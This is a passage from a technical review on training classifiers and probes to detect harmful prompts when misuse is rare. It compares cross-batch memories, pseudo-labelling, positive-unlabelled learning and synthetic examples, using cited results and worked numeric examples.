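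A memory reserved for harmful examples would hold more of them, but they would be older because harmful examples are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the vectors in a full memory of 64 would be 1,000 batches old on average, compared with 128 for the mixed queue. Many fine-tuning runs are shorter than that. Chu and colleagues trained TWGuard for about 500 updates, and a run of that length would include only 16 harmful prompts at that prevalence.

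### How quickly do stored representations go stale?

Each update changes the encoder, so a stored vector gradually stops matching what the encoder would now compute. Wang and colleagues measured this drift as the squared distance between an image's representations at two points in training. Drift over 10 updates was small throughout training, while drift over 100 or 1,000 updates was large early in training, decreased after about 3,000 updates, and decreased further when the learning rate fell. They also proved, for a simple loss, that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the drift.

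He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, found drift to be a much bigger problem. Their method, MoCo, learns without labels by matching two altered versions of the same image. It computes the stored vectors with a second encoder, whose parameters θₖ follow those of the main encoder, θ_q, slowly:

θₖ ← mθₖ + (1 − m)θ_q

With m = 0, the second encoder is a copy of the main one, and training failed to converge even though the queue covered only 16 batches. Accuracy on a later classification test was 55.2% with m = 0.9, 59.0% with m = 0.999 and 58.9% with m = 0.9999.

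Wang and colleagues used no slow encoder, yet their memory could span about 930 batches. Much of the difference may be due to their search networks starting from pretrained weights and warming up before using the memory, while He and colleagues trained from scratch. A guard model also starts from a pretrained network and usually has a low learning rate, so its representations may drift slowly, but these studies didn't measure drift in a language model.

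A slow encoder helps less as positives become rarer, because the memory takes more batches to fill. Suppose the main encoder jumped to new parameters and stayed there. With m = 0.999, the second encoder would cover 1.6% of the distance in 16 updates, 23% in 256 and 86% in 2,000. It would keep a short queue consistent, but not a memory that takes 2,000 batches to fill. Setting m to 0.9999 reduces the 86% to 18%, but in a 500-update run the second encoder would barely move from its initial parameters. The method also needs a second copy of the model, which requires substantial computing resources for a guard model with billions of parameters.

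A stale memory can give worse results than no memory. Ajanthan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Cross Batch Normalization for Metric Learning*, tested a memory of earlier batches on two of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues had used, the product photographs and a set of clothing photographs. They used batches of 64 and a memory holding half the training set. The table gives the share of searches whose top result was correct, averaged over three runs.

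| Training method | Products | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 75.9% | 88.8% |
| No memory, batches of 512 | 79.6% | 90.4% |
| Memory | 76.8% | 86.2% |
| Memory, plus the ordinary loss within the batch | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Memory with rescaled vectors | 80.6% | 91.5% |

The plain memory lowered the score on clothing, and its results on products varied widely between runs. Adding the loss within the batch made training more stable. According to Ajanthan and colleagues, the original memory's code had this trick but the paper didn't mention it. Their own repair needs one extra line of code. For each element of a stored vector, it computes

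new value = (old value − memory mean) / memory s.d. × batch s.d. + batch mean

where s.d. is the standard deviation. If the whole cloud of representations has moved or stretched since the program stored the vectors, this moves them along with it.

This repair would fail for a memory that holds only harmful examples. Suppose a feature averages 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. If the current batch is all harmless, the formula shifts the stored harmful prompts from an average of 4 to 0, the same as the harmless ones. A mixed queue avoids this because its mean also comes mostly from harmless examples. A team with a separate harmful memory could measure the shift on harmless examples and apply it to the harmful ones, but this would work only if both classes drift in the same way.

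### Storing the examples themselves

A program can also store the inputs and run them through the current model at every update. This keeps the outputs up to date, but each stored example then takes as much computation as a new one.

Mohammadi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking Regularization for Critical Rare Classes*, used such a buffer to reduce false alarms when a detector has to catch nearly every positive. They combined batches of 32 with a buffer of 32 positives, ranked all the inputs by score, and added this term to the usual loss:

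penalty = average of r² over the positives

Here r is a positive's rank, counted from the highest score and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Squaring makes the lowest-ranked positives count most. For example, with two positives, four negatives and unscaled ranks, positives at ranks 1 and 4 give squares that add up to 17, and catching both positives means accepting two false alarms. At ranks 2 and 3, the squares add up to 13, and catching both means accepting only one false alarm. But AUROC is 0.75 in both cases.

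Ranks change in jumps, so their ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere. The program instead raises each positive's score in proportion to how much its rank adds to the loss, ranks the inputs again, and uses the change in ranks as a substitute gradient.

Once the buffer is full, each new positive replaces the one that the model scores highest, so the difficult positives stay. Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with a first-in-first-out buffer on photographs of skin lesions, some of them melanomas:

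| Training method | FPR at 95% recall | FPR at 98% recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 45.9% | 49.8% | 0.857 |
| With the penalty, dropping the highest-scoring positive | 37.9% | 49.4% | 0.868 |
| With the penalty, dropping the oldest positive | 47.6% | 59.2% | 0.831 |

The first-in-first-out buffer did worse than no buffer, so the whole gain depends on keeping the difficult positives. But the test set has only about 117 melanomas, and the FPR at 95% recall depends on how the model scores the hardest six or so. The data are also less imbalanced than the reported 1:176, since 584 melanomas in 33,126 images is 1.76%, or one in 57.

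The gains look larger on small photographs from CIFAR-10, with 100 negatives per positive. Cross-entropy alone had an FPR of 45.0% at 95% recall. Adding the penalty lowered it to 43.6% without a buffer and 26.2% with one. But the buffered positives also entered the ordinary loss, so about half of every combined batch was positive. The comparison did not include plain cross-entropy with balanced batches, which might have produced much of the same gain.

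In these tests too, the buffer hardly served as a memory of earlier batches. At that ratio, the training set has only about 50 positives, so a buffer of 32 puts most of them into every update. The CIFAR-100 version has about 25 positives, fewer than the buffer can hold.

For most misuse detectors, the penalty also favours the wrong end of the ranking. In the example with six inputs, it is lower when the harmful inputs rank 2 and 3 than when they rank 1 and 4. With ranks 2 and 3, a harmless input scores highest, so a detector allowed no false alarms would catch neither harmful input, whereas with ranks 1 and 4 it would catch one. Keeping the highest-scoring harmless prompts and penalising those instead would suit a low FPR better, but the paper didn't test this.

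Wrong labels are another risk. A working model will keep giving a low score to a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful, so the prompt may never leave the buffer. Mohammadi and colleagues flipped up to half the labels on CIFAR-10 and found their method about as robust as its closest rival, but that result doesn't show whether the buffer had filled up with mislabelled images.

### Running estimates for AUPRC

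The memory can be much smaller if it stores statistics instead of examples. *Stochastic Optimization of Areas Under Precision-Recall Curves with Provable Convergence* (2021) uses this approach in SOAP, an algorithm that trains a model directly for average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC.

A small batch is almost useless for estimating precision when the threshold is set at a given positive's score. Suppose 50 harmful and 50 harmless inputs out of a million score at least as high as a certain harmful prompt, so precision at that threshold is 50%. A random batch of 32 has a 99.7% chance of containing none of those 100 inputs, which leaves the batch's precision undefined. If it contains exactly one, the estimate is either 0% or 100%.

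The program therefore keeps two running averages for each positive: the share of inputs that are harmful and score at least as high, and the share of all inputs that score at least as high. In the example these are 0.005% and 0.01%, and their ratio is 50%. When a positive comes up in training, the program mixes the current batch's values into its two averages:

u ← (1 − β)u + β × (value in the current batch)

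A small β averages over many batches but reacts slowly when the model's scores change. In practice, the program replaces each yes-or-no comparison of scores with a smooth function so that the gradient isn't zero.

These averages also go stale when positives are rare, because a positive's averages change only when it is in the batch. Under the published guarantee, the average squared length of the gradient after T updates with n₁ positives is at most proportional to (n₁/T)^(2/5). Keeping the same bound with twice as many positives takes twice as many updates, and halving the bound takes 5.7 times as many. *Momentum Accelerates the Convergence of Stochastic AUPRC Maximization* (2021) reports that the dependence on n₁ disappears if every update includes all the positives, which is practical for a probe but rarely for a guard model.

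The guarantee is also only that training approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the objective. It doesn't imply that the detector will be better than one trained with cross-entropy, and each update still needs at least one positive example.

### Why contrastive learning can collapse with two classes

Filling the memory doesn't help if the loss itself handles imbalance badly. Supervised contrastive learning pulls together all examples of the same class and pushes the others away. For an example with representation zᵢ, the loss is

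−(1/|Pᵢ|) Σ log [exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ)]

The first sum runs over Pᵢ, the other examples p of the same class, and the second over all other examples a in the batch. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near examples from far ones.

In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested this loss on three pairs of natural classes, such as bees and wasps. They trained each encoder on 9,000 to 15,000 images, then fitted a final layer to a small balanced set. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three pairs. The test sets were balanced, so guessing gives 50%.

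| Method | 50% positives | 5% positives | 1% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 78% | 62% | 60% |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 89% | 58% | 56% |
| PaCo, with a queue of 8,192 | 88% | 64% | 55% |
| At most three same-class partners per example | 87% | 82% | 75% |
| Supervised Minority | – | 84% | 80% |
| Supervised Prototypes | 90% | 83% | 77% |

The contrastive loss goes from well above cross-entropy to below it. The crossover is at about 20% positives in the paper's main text, but between 7.5% and 10% in its supplement.

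PaCo has learned class centres, and a queue and slow encoder like MoCo's. When 1% of examples are positive, the queue holds about 82 positives, but PaCo does no better than the version without a memory. The queue has nearly the same class mix as the batches, so it supplies more examples without changing the imbalance.

Mildenberger and colleagues trace the failure to the start of training. A network with random weights gives nearly identical representations to all images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (identical directions give 1). They prove that an example's gradient is small when the representations are this similar and nearly all the other examples in the batch share its class. With 1% positives, the 99% of examples that are negative have small gradients, so very little pushes the classes apart and the representations stay close together.

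In this collapse, the distance between classes is close to zero, and so is the distance between examples of the same class. A common diagnostic measures only the distance within a class, so the collapse looks like success. Checking how many of an example's nearest neighbours share its class reveals the problem.

Both repairs weaken the pull among common examples:

- Supervised Minority pulls all the rare examples together, but pulls each common example only towards an altered version of itself.
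- Supervised Prototypes fixes one target for each class at opposite ends of the space, and pulls an example towards its target only while the two are still far apart.

Some of the two repairs' lead over cross-entropy in the table could come from a better threshold, because the contrastive encoders got a final layer fitted to balanced data. But the repairs also led on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In a test on heart scans, 4% of them from patients with a heart attack on record, cross-entropy scored 0.724, the ordinary contrastive loss 0.619, and the two repairs 0.777 and 0.779.

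A guard model may not collapse in this way, because it starts from pretrained weights. In the paper's measurements, a pretrained image network gave an average similarity of only 0.09. The repairs would also need adapting to text, because cropping or recolouring a photograph keeps its meaning, but changing a few words can turn a harmful prompt into a harmless one.

### A memory used after training

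Wilkie and colleagues trained their network-attack detector with the triplet loss, using informative triplets picked from the current batch. After training, the detector classifies new traffic by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the training examples. These stored examples are also a memory, but their vectors aren't stale, because the finished encoder can compute them all.

Wilkie and colleagues report that their method is competitive with existing ones at ten examples per attack type and better in most settings with 20 or more. They prefer triplets to the ordinary contrastive loss because that loss pulls all benign traffic towards one point, even though the traffic is varied. Harmless prompts are at least as varied, so the argument probably applies to misuse detection too. A nearest-neighbour detector could also add a newly discovered jailbreak to its stored examples without retraining,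 though it would catch variants only if the encoder placed them close to the stored example.

### Which misuse detectors could use a memory?

Most guard models and probes train with cross-entropy, which computes the loss for each example without comparing it to others. A program could still feed stored representations from earlier batches to a guard model's final layer, but they would train only that layer. Including a harmful prompt in the current batch trains every layer that the team is fine-tuning.

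Probes on a frozen language model need a memory even less. The language model doesn't change, so a team can compute its activations once and reuse them for every update. Kramár and colleagues did this with their entire training set.

A team with a fixed dataset also has no reason to wait for harmful prompts. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a buffer of 64 takes 2,000 random batches to fill, but a program can pick 64 harmful prompts from the training set before the first update. Running them through the model takes the same compute whether they come from a buffer or the dataset. A cross-batch memory makes more sense if the data arrive as a stream that the team can't revisit, or if the loss needs thousands of comparisons and the model is too large for big batches.

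A useful experiment would train a guard model with a contrastive or triplet loss and compare a queue with a sampler that guarantees two harmful prompts per batch. Two are enough to form triplets with a harmful anchor, and neither prompt's embedding is stale. The comparison should measure recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because the image studies mostly report search performance, accuracy on balanced test sets, or results at false-positive rates far too high for a chatbot.

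## Can pseudo-labels from an older model be trusted when misuse is rare?

A cross-batch memory reuses examples that are already labelled. A developer's logs probably contain many more harmful prompts, but these are unlabelled. In self-training, an existing classifier, the teacher, gives each log a pseudo-label. A new classifier, the student, then trains on the pseudo-labelled logs, usually together with the human-labelled data, and can become the teacher for another round. The only direct test of this on harmful prompts used data in which harm is common. The other evidence comes from theory, image benchmarks, speech recognition and malware detection.

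A pseudo-label is stale if an earlier version of the model assigned it. The current model would sometimes label the same prompt differently. Labels also go out of date when misuse changes, because a teacher trained on last year's attacks may miss this year's. Relabelling the logs with the current model helps if that model has improved, but not if the attack is new to both versions.

### What the teacher gets wrong

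Suppose a team has 1,000,000 logs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a teacher with a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.5%.

| Pseudo-label | Really harmful | Really harmless | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 600 | 4,995 | 89% |
| Harmless | 400 | 994,005 | 0.04% |

Most of the pseudo-positives are wrong. Nearly all the pseudo-negatives are correct, but mainly because 99.9% of the logs were harmless.

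As with Lee's labels, the damage depends on whether the errors are random. If the teacher made its mistakes at random within each class, the chance that it marks input x as harmful would be

F + (R − F) × P(harmful | x)

where R is its recall and F its FPR. This rises with the true probability of harm, so a student with enough data could still learn the right ranking. But a real teacher's mistakes depend on the input, and a flexible enough student can simply reproduce them.

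### Raising the confidence cut-off

Many systems use only the pseudo-labels that the teacher is confident about. *CRUPL* (2025), a method for detecting cyberattacks on smart grids, assigns a label only if the most probable class has a probability above a set threshold.

The table shows what a stricter cut-off for "harmful" does in the example, assuming the teacher's raw scores have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread in both classes.

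| FPR at the cut-off | Harmful prompts marked harmful | Harmless prompts marked harmful | Precision | Harmful prompts below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 600 | 4,995 | 11% | 400 |
| 0.1% | 397 | 999 | 28% | 603 |
| 0.01% | 187 | 100 | 65% | 813 |
| 0.001% | 76 | 10 | 88% | 924 |

A higher cut-off makes the pseudo-positives more accurate, but it leaves fewer of them, and they are the prompts that the teacher already detects best. If the team labels everything below the cut-off as harmless, the number of mislabelled harmful prompts more than doubles, from 400 to 924.

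The team could leave out the uncertain prompts instead. Teams usually do this by requiring the same confidence for both classes, which makes the imbalance much worse. If the teacher's probabilities are calibrated for these logs and the team keeps only labels with at least 95% confidence, about 20 prompts are labeled harmful and about 997,000 are labeled harmless. The ratio of harmless to harmful prompts goes from 999:1 in the logs to about 50,000:1 in the pseudo-labels, and nearly 500 harmful prompts are still labeled harmless.

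*C-Score* (2026) warns that when the logs contain things that the labelled data don't, the teacher's confidence can stop indicating whether a label is right, so the unlabelled data can mislead the student systematically. For example, a teacher may be very confident that a new jailbreak is harmless.

### How the imbalance feeds on itself

*Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* (Kim, Hur and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect on CIFAR-10. The most common class had 150 times as many images as the rarest, but a standard method gave it 1,046 times as many pseudo-labels. Models trained on such pseudo-labels often did worse on the rare classes than a model trained only on the labelled images.

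A student that learns from these labels becomes more biased towards the common class, and the bias grows when it labels the next round. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, found that pseudo-labels can favour some classes even when the labelled and unlabelled images are balanced across classes. One cause is that some classes look alike. For example, a widely used method often labelled ships as planes, and it almost never corrected such mistakes on its own.

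Kim and colleagues' remedy, DARP, forces the pseudo-labels to add up to a known number for each class while changing them as little as possible. It minimises

Σ wₘ × KL(new labelₘ ‖ old labelₘ)

where each label is a set of class probabilities and KL measures how far the new set is from the old one. The weight wₘ is larger for confident labels, so uncertain ones move more. DARP reduced the error of three self-training methods on balanced tests by up to 31%, 53% and 77%.

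With two classes and equal weights, this adjustment is the constant shift in log-odds that corrects for a new prevalence, so it doesn't change the teacher's ranking. If the example teacher marks exactly 1,000 prompts as harmful, the total is right, but about 650 of them are harmless. A calibrated teacher's probabilities already add up to about 1,000, so a team that trains on them directly wouldn't need to align them.

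*CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) instead favours the rare classes. It reports that existing methods labelled too few images as rare, but that the rare labels they did assign were usually right. Each round of CReST therefore adds pseudo-labelled examples to the labelled set, picking those from rare classes more often. This is sensible if the rare labels are precise. It would suit the example teacher at the 95% cut-off, where about 19 of 20 pseudo-positives are right, but at the original cut-off it would mostly add false alarms. A team could easily miss the difference, because even the original cut-off has a precision of 99% on a balanced test set. Many safety datasets are also balanced, and Wang and colleagues note that CReST does not work when the labelled data are balanced, because it takes its sampling rates from them.

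Other methods lower the confidence cut-off for classes that the model finds difficult. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment*, object that this adjusts the cut-off according to a class's recall, when clean labels depend on its precision. The example supports their objection. The teacher misses 40% of harmful prompts, so a recall-based method would probably lower the cut-off even though nine in ten of the teacher's pseudo-positives are already wrong.

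Wang and colleagues correct the bias by applying a form of logit adjustment to the teacher's raw scores. They use a running average of the teacher's predicted class probabilities, so they don't need to know the true class frequencies. On ImageNet, a large image benchmark, with labels for 0.2% of the images, they report a 26% gain in accuracy over earlier methods. But the method treats any imbalance in the predictions as bias, and in misuse logs most of the imbalance is real. If the average predicted probability of harm were 0.1%, a full-strength adjustment would raise the log-odds of harm by 6.9 for every prompt. If the example teacher then picked the more probable class, it would mark about 79,000 prompts as harmful, but only 921 of them would be harmful.

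### Repeated self-training in a solvable model

*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyzes many rounds of pseudo-labelling in a simple case. The inputs form two round clusters in very many dimensions, one per class, and the classifier is a weighted sum plus an intercept, like a linear probe. The first classifier trains on labelled data. In each later round, the current classifier labels a new batch, and the next one trains on those labels with a penalty on large weights. The analysis uses the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions agreed well with simulations.

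With only a few rounds of pseudo-labelling, keeping only the confident labels and moving them close to 0 or 1 works best. Over many rounds, training on the probabilities with a very weak penalty works better, because each round changes the classifier only slightly and the small improvements add up with little noise. With balanced classes, the final classifier is nearly as accurate as one trained on the same amount of correctly labelled data.

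With imbalanced classes, plain self-training falls well short of that. The penalty shrinks the weights in every round but doesn't act on the intercept, which can become so large by comparison that the classifier gives nearly every input the same label. Takahashi proposes two remedies:

- Bias-fixing keeps the intercept of the first classifier.
- Pseudo-label annealing multiplies the raw score by 1 + at in round t, where a is a small positive constant, before turning it into a probability. This gradually makes the labels harder and offsets the shrinking of the weights.

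With both remedies, self-training nearly matched training on true labels even when only 20% of the examples were positive. That is 200 times the 0.1% prevalence in the example, and Takahashi's formula for squared-error loss suggests that the difference matters. With the cluster spread from one of the paper's examples, the weights take 1.2 times as long to reach the right direction at 20% positives as with balanced classes. At 0.1%, they take about 90 times as long, and moving the threshold can't correct their direction.

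### When unlabelled data helped

Yang and Xu (2020) got large gains from a single round of self-training in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) with a class ratio of 100:1, then added five times as many unlabelled images. The table gives the error on balanced test sets.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
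|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 29.64% | 19.98% |
| Plus unlabelled images, balanced | 17.48% | 13.02% |
| Plus unlabelled images, 100:1 | 18.74% | 14.65% |
| Plus unlabelled images, 200:1 | 20.06% | 15.04% |

The rare classes tended to gain the most. Unlike resampling, this method adds new examples. The rarest class in CIFAR-10 had about 50 labelled images, and the unlabelled set with the same imbalance ratio contained about 250 more images of that class.

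When Yang and Xu mixed images from other classes into the unlabelled set, self-training helped only if at least 60% of the unlabelled images were relevant. At 60%, it stopped helping once the relevant images were more imbalanced than 50:1, the ratio of the labelled set in that test. Misuse logs fit their warning that unlabelled data in very imbalanced applications, such as medical diagnosis, will also contain few positives and a lot of irrelevant material.

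They also proved a theorem about a detector that uses one number, which averages μ₁ among positives and μ₀ among negatives. The best boundary for balanced classes is halfway between the two. Suppose the student estimates it as the midpoint between the average pseudo-positive and the average pseudo-negative. If a share p of the pseudo-positives and a share q of the pseudo-negatives are right, then with enough data the estimate approaches

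(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + (p − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)/2

For the example teacher, p is 0.107 and q is 0.9996, which puts the student's boundary only 5% of the way from the negatives' average to the positives'. With the score distributions assumed earlier, the student would flag about 44% of harmless prompts. More unlabelled data would only bring the student's boundary closer to this bad one, although Yang and Xu say that more unlabelled data is always helpful. The theorem assumes that mislabelled prompts are typical of their true class, but a real teacher's false alarms look more like harmful prompts than most harmless ones do, so the boundary would be somewhere else.

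### Fresh labels or old ones?

Relabelling the logs removes some old errors if the model has improved. If recall rises from 60% to 80% at the same FPR, the number of harmful prompts marked harmless falls from 400 to 200 in every 1,000. But a model that relabels its data after every update trains on its own latest output, so a small drift towards "harmless" immediately affects its next training labels.

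In speech recognition, a model that trains on its own transcripts of unlabelled recordings can suddenly collapse and return empty transcripts if it constantly regenerates them. *SlimIPL* (2020) prevents this with a cache of recordings and the transcripts that earlier states of the model gave them. Each update has a set probability of replacing a cached recording with a new one. The model therefore learns from a mix of its earlier states, which works somewhat like averaging several models. *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR* (2022) also describes the cache as a way to prevent collapse. The equivalent failure in a misuse detector would be labelling everything harmless.

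A slowly updated teacher can serve the same purpose. Mean Teacher, as Li and colleagues describe it, takes its pseudo-labels from a moving average of the model's parameters, much like the slow encoder in MoCo. *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (2022) notes that this takes a lot of memory, which the cache avoids. The paper's method also adjusts how quickly cached labels are replaced, based on how much the pseudo-labels are changing.

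These results show that somewhat stale labels can keep training stable, not that they are more accurate than fresh ones. The results also don't involve a rare class. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random cache of 1,000 logs would contain about one harmful prompt, so it could stabilise training on the negatives with almost no effect on the positives.

No schedule for refreshing labels helps when misuse itself has changed. Suppose 200 of the 400 prompts that the teacher misses use a new jailbreak it never detects. The pseudo-negatives are still only 0.04% wrong overall, but every label for this jailbreak is wrong, so the student trains on 200 examples of it marked harmless. Correcting them takes new human labels, which can arrive months late, as they did in Lee's simulation.

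*Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data* (Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking for changed data by training a second classifier to tell the labelled data from the unlabelled data. If it does no better than chance, the two sets are probably similar. This check could reveal a large change in traffic, but 200 prompts in a million would hardly affect the result, and a change it did detect could be in harmless traffic, which changes all the time.

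### Tests on malware and harmful prompts

Thirumuruganathan and colleagues also used self-training to adapt malware detectors to new data. A detector trained on the Ember dataset had an F1 of 0.725 on another dataset, UCSB-Packed, compared with 0.986 for one trained on UCSB-Packed. Two self-training methods, which both first learn a better representation of the files, raised the 0.725 to 0.916 and 0.938. In one, a classifier trained on labelled data labels the new data, and a second classifier trained on those pseudo-labels then labels the original data. Both classifiers use the same encoder. The methods work best when the labelled, unlabelled and test data come from about the same period, so they are better suited to a training set that was unrepresentative from the start than to attacks that keep changing.

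Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tested self-training for detecting harmful prompts and responses. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model with 180 million parameters, on 200 or 2,000 labelled examples from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and used the rest of its training set without labels.

In FixMatch, the simplest of Dinută and colleagues' three methods, the model labels a prompt and then trains to give the same label to a reworded version. The rewording gives the model something to learn beyond repeating its own labels. They had uncensored language models write the rewordings, replacing suspicious phrases with others that keep the same intent. MarginMatch also averages, over earlier passes, the gap between the top class's raw score and the next highest, and drops labels that have not been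 stable.

The table gives F1 for harmful prompts, averaged over three choices of labelled examples. OAIMod and Aegis 2.0 are datasets from other sources.

| Training | WildGuard | OAIMod | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| 200 labels, FixMatch | 0.783 | 0.544 | 0.670 |
| 200 labels, MarginMatch | 0.783 | 0.583 | 0.670 |
| 2,000 labels | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
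| 2,000 labels, FixMatch | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |
| 2,000 labels, MarginMatch | 0.855 | 0.579 | 0.762 |
| All 77,013 labels | 0.870 | – | – |

On prompts from the same source, self-training with 2,000 labels closed more than half of the gap to training on every label, but it made the model clearly worse on OAIMod. Checking the label history added almost nothing on WildGuard, so these results give little evidence that older predictions improve the labels.

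The results for responses are less consistent. With 200 labels, Dinută and colleagues report gains of 7 to 8 points on the two outside datasets, but those come from the best of six variants. Half of the 12 results on these datasets are worse than those of the model trained on labels alone. With 2,000 labels, their third method, MultiMatch, did better than training on labels alone on all three response tests.

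Some of the benefit may come from the rewordings rather than the pseudo-labels, because the comparison models were trained without rewordings. Using simple translation into another language and back instead lowered F1 on Aegis 2.0 prompts from 0.642 to between 0.546 and 0.571 with 200 labels. Half of the examples in the labelled sets were harmful, and harm is common throughout WildGuardMix. The experiment therefore shows that self-training can save labelling work on a benchmark, but it doesn't test the case where nine in ten pseudo-positives are wrong.

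### Treating the logs as a mixture

A team can also use unlabelled logs without a teacher. In positive-unlabelled learning, the training data consist of known positives and a set of unlabelled examples, which contains both classes. If f₁ and f₀ are the distributions of harmful and harmless prompts, the distribution of the logs is

f_logs(x) = πf₁(x) + (1 − π)f₀(x)

Let ℓ₁ be the loss on a prompt if its label is "harmful" and ℓ₀ the loss if its label is "harmless". Ordinary training would minimise π times the average ℓ₁ over positives plus (1 − π) times the average ℓ₀ over negatives. There are no labelled negatives, but the mixture formula makes it possible to replace them:

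loss = π × avg₁(ℓ₁) + avg_logs(ℓ₀) − π × avg₁(ℓ₀)

Here avg₁ is an average over the known positives, and avg_logs is an average over all the logs. The second term computes the loss as if every log were harmless, and the third subtracts what the hidden positives wrongly add to it. The loss that Jacovi and colleagues used for biomedical abstracts makes the same kind of correction.

The subtraction can make the total loss negative if a flexible model memorises the known positives and gives them scores ever closer to 1, because ℓ₀ then becomes very large. A common fix is to keep the sum of the last two terms from falling below zero. The known positives must also be representative of the misuse in the logs, and rewritten prompts and bulletin-board titles are not.

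The formula needs π as well. Kim and colleagues estimate class sizes from a model's known error rates, and for two classes their method reduces to

π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

The example teacher flags 0.5595% of logs, so the estimate of π is (0.5595 − 0.5) / (60 − 0.5), or 0.1%. This is exactly right only because the false positive rate, F, is known exactly. If the team measured F on 10,000 harmless prompts, its standard error would be about 0.07 percentage points, and the resulting error in π would be about 0.12 points, which is larger than π itself. Kim and colleagues set aside ten labelled images per class for their estimate, far too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.5%.

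At such a low prevalence, the team could skip the correction and treat all the logs as harmless. A classifier trained to separate known positives from the logs would ideally rank prompts by f₁/f_logs. This ratio rises whenever f₁/f₀ rises, so the ideal ranking stays the same. The main danger is that a large model memorises the incorrect "harmless" labels on the 1,000 hidden positives.

The teacher's flags can reduce that danger if people check them before training. By reading the 5,595 flagged logs, the team would find 600 harmful prompts, which it could move from the negatives to the positives. The team would have to read about 600,000 randomly chosen logs to find as many.

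## Do synthetic harmful examples and difficult harmless ones do more than rebalancing?

Copying a harmful example gives it more influence in training but adds no information about what other harmful prompts look like. A new harmful example can add information, whether it comes from real traffic or a language model. New harmless examples can also help correct false alarms if they look enough like harmful prompts. The evidence comes from guard models, OpenAI's content-moderation system and related tasks such as detecting spam, network attacks and prompt injection.

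A language model has read far more spam and hate speech than any team has labelled, so its examples can go beyond the team's own, which SMOTE's can't. But its idea of a harmful prompt differs from the real thing. Suppose a team has ten real positives and uses them to estimate the positives' average on a feature with a standard deviation of 1. The generated examples average 0.4 too high. If n is the total number of positives and s the share that are generated,

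expected squared error = 1/n + (0.4s)²

| Positives | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 real | 0.100 |
| 10 real, each copied any number of times | 0.100 |
| 10 real, 10 generated | 0.090 |
| 10 real, 90 generated | 0.140 |
| 10 real, 190 generated | 0.149 |
| 20 real | 0.050 |

Adding a few generated examples reduces random error more than it increases bias, but when many are added, bias becomes the main source of error. The formula overstates the benefit of generated examples because it treats them as independent of one another.

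### How far can a language model stretch a few positives?

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested synthetic spam with their email-spam probes. They gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails, plus any it had already written, and asked for up to five new ones at a time. For the five best probe designs, adding one generated email per real one raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 10.4 percentage points. Doubling the number of real emails had about the same effect. Tenfold and twentyfold expansion gave worse results, especially with very few real emails.

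Extra weight on the positives probably doesn't explain the gain, because the linear probes already gave the two classes equal total weight. Copying every spam email would have changed little. But under the same weighting, adding generated emails reduces the weight of the real ones, which falls to only 5% of the positives' total after a twentyfold expansion.

The generated emails also lacked variety. The program rejected exact duplicates but not paraphrases, and people who read the output found some very similar emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's style. Probes that compare an input with the average positive and the average negative got much worse as the number of generated emails grew, as expected from the calculation above. Probes built on a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a large set of mostly inactive features,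 kept improving even at twentyfold expansion, so the best amount of synthetic data depends on the probe.

Spam is also easy for a language model to write, but a model that has never been given examples of a new kind of jailbreak may not be able to write varied ones.

OpenAI found a similar limit with far more data. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's moderation classifier, which detects sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The researchers generated twice as many examples as they had labelled and took each label from the prompt or from the examples given to the generator, without checking the output. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. They suspect that noisy data helps only teams with almost no labels. This fits the formula, in which adding 100 generated positives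 to 100 real ones raises the error from 0.010 to 0.045.

### How many examples, and of how many kinds?

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instructions. The training sets contained 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive. The median number of conversations needed to get half of a probe's eventual improvement (the "half-gain size") was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instructions.

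Instructions aren't much harder to learn one kind of conversation at a time. A probe needs 7 to 11 synthetic examples of a kind to reach half its gain on that kind, whatever the concept. The difference is in how well examples of one kind prepare the probe for another. Checkervarty measures this with a transfer AUROC, T, by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. For K kinds, a mixed training set needs to be larger than a set of a single kind by a factor of roughly

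R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

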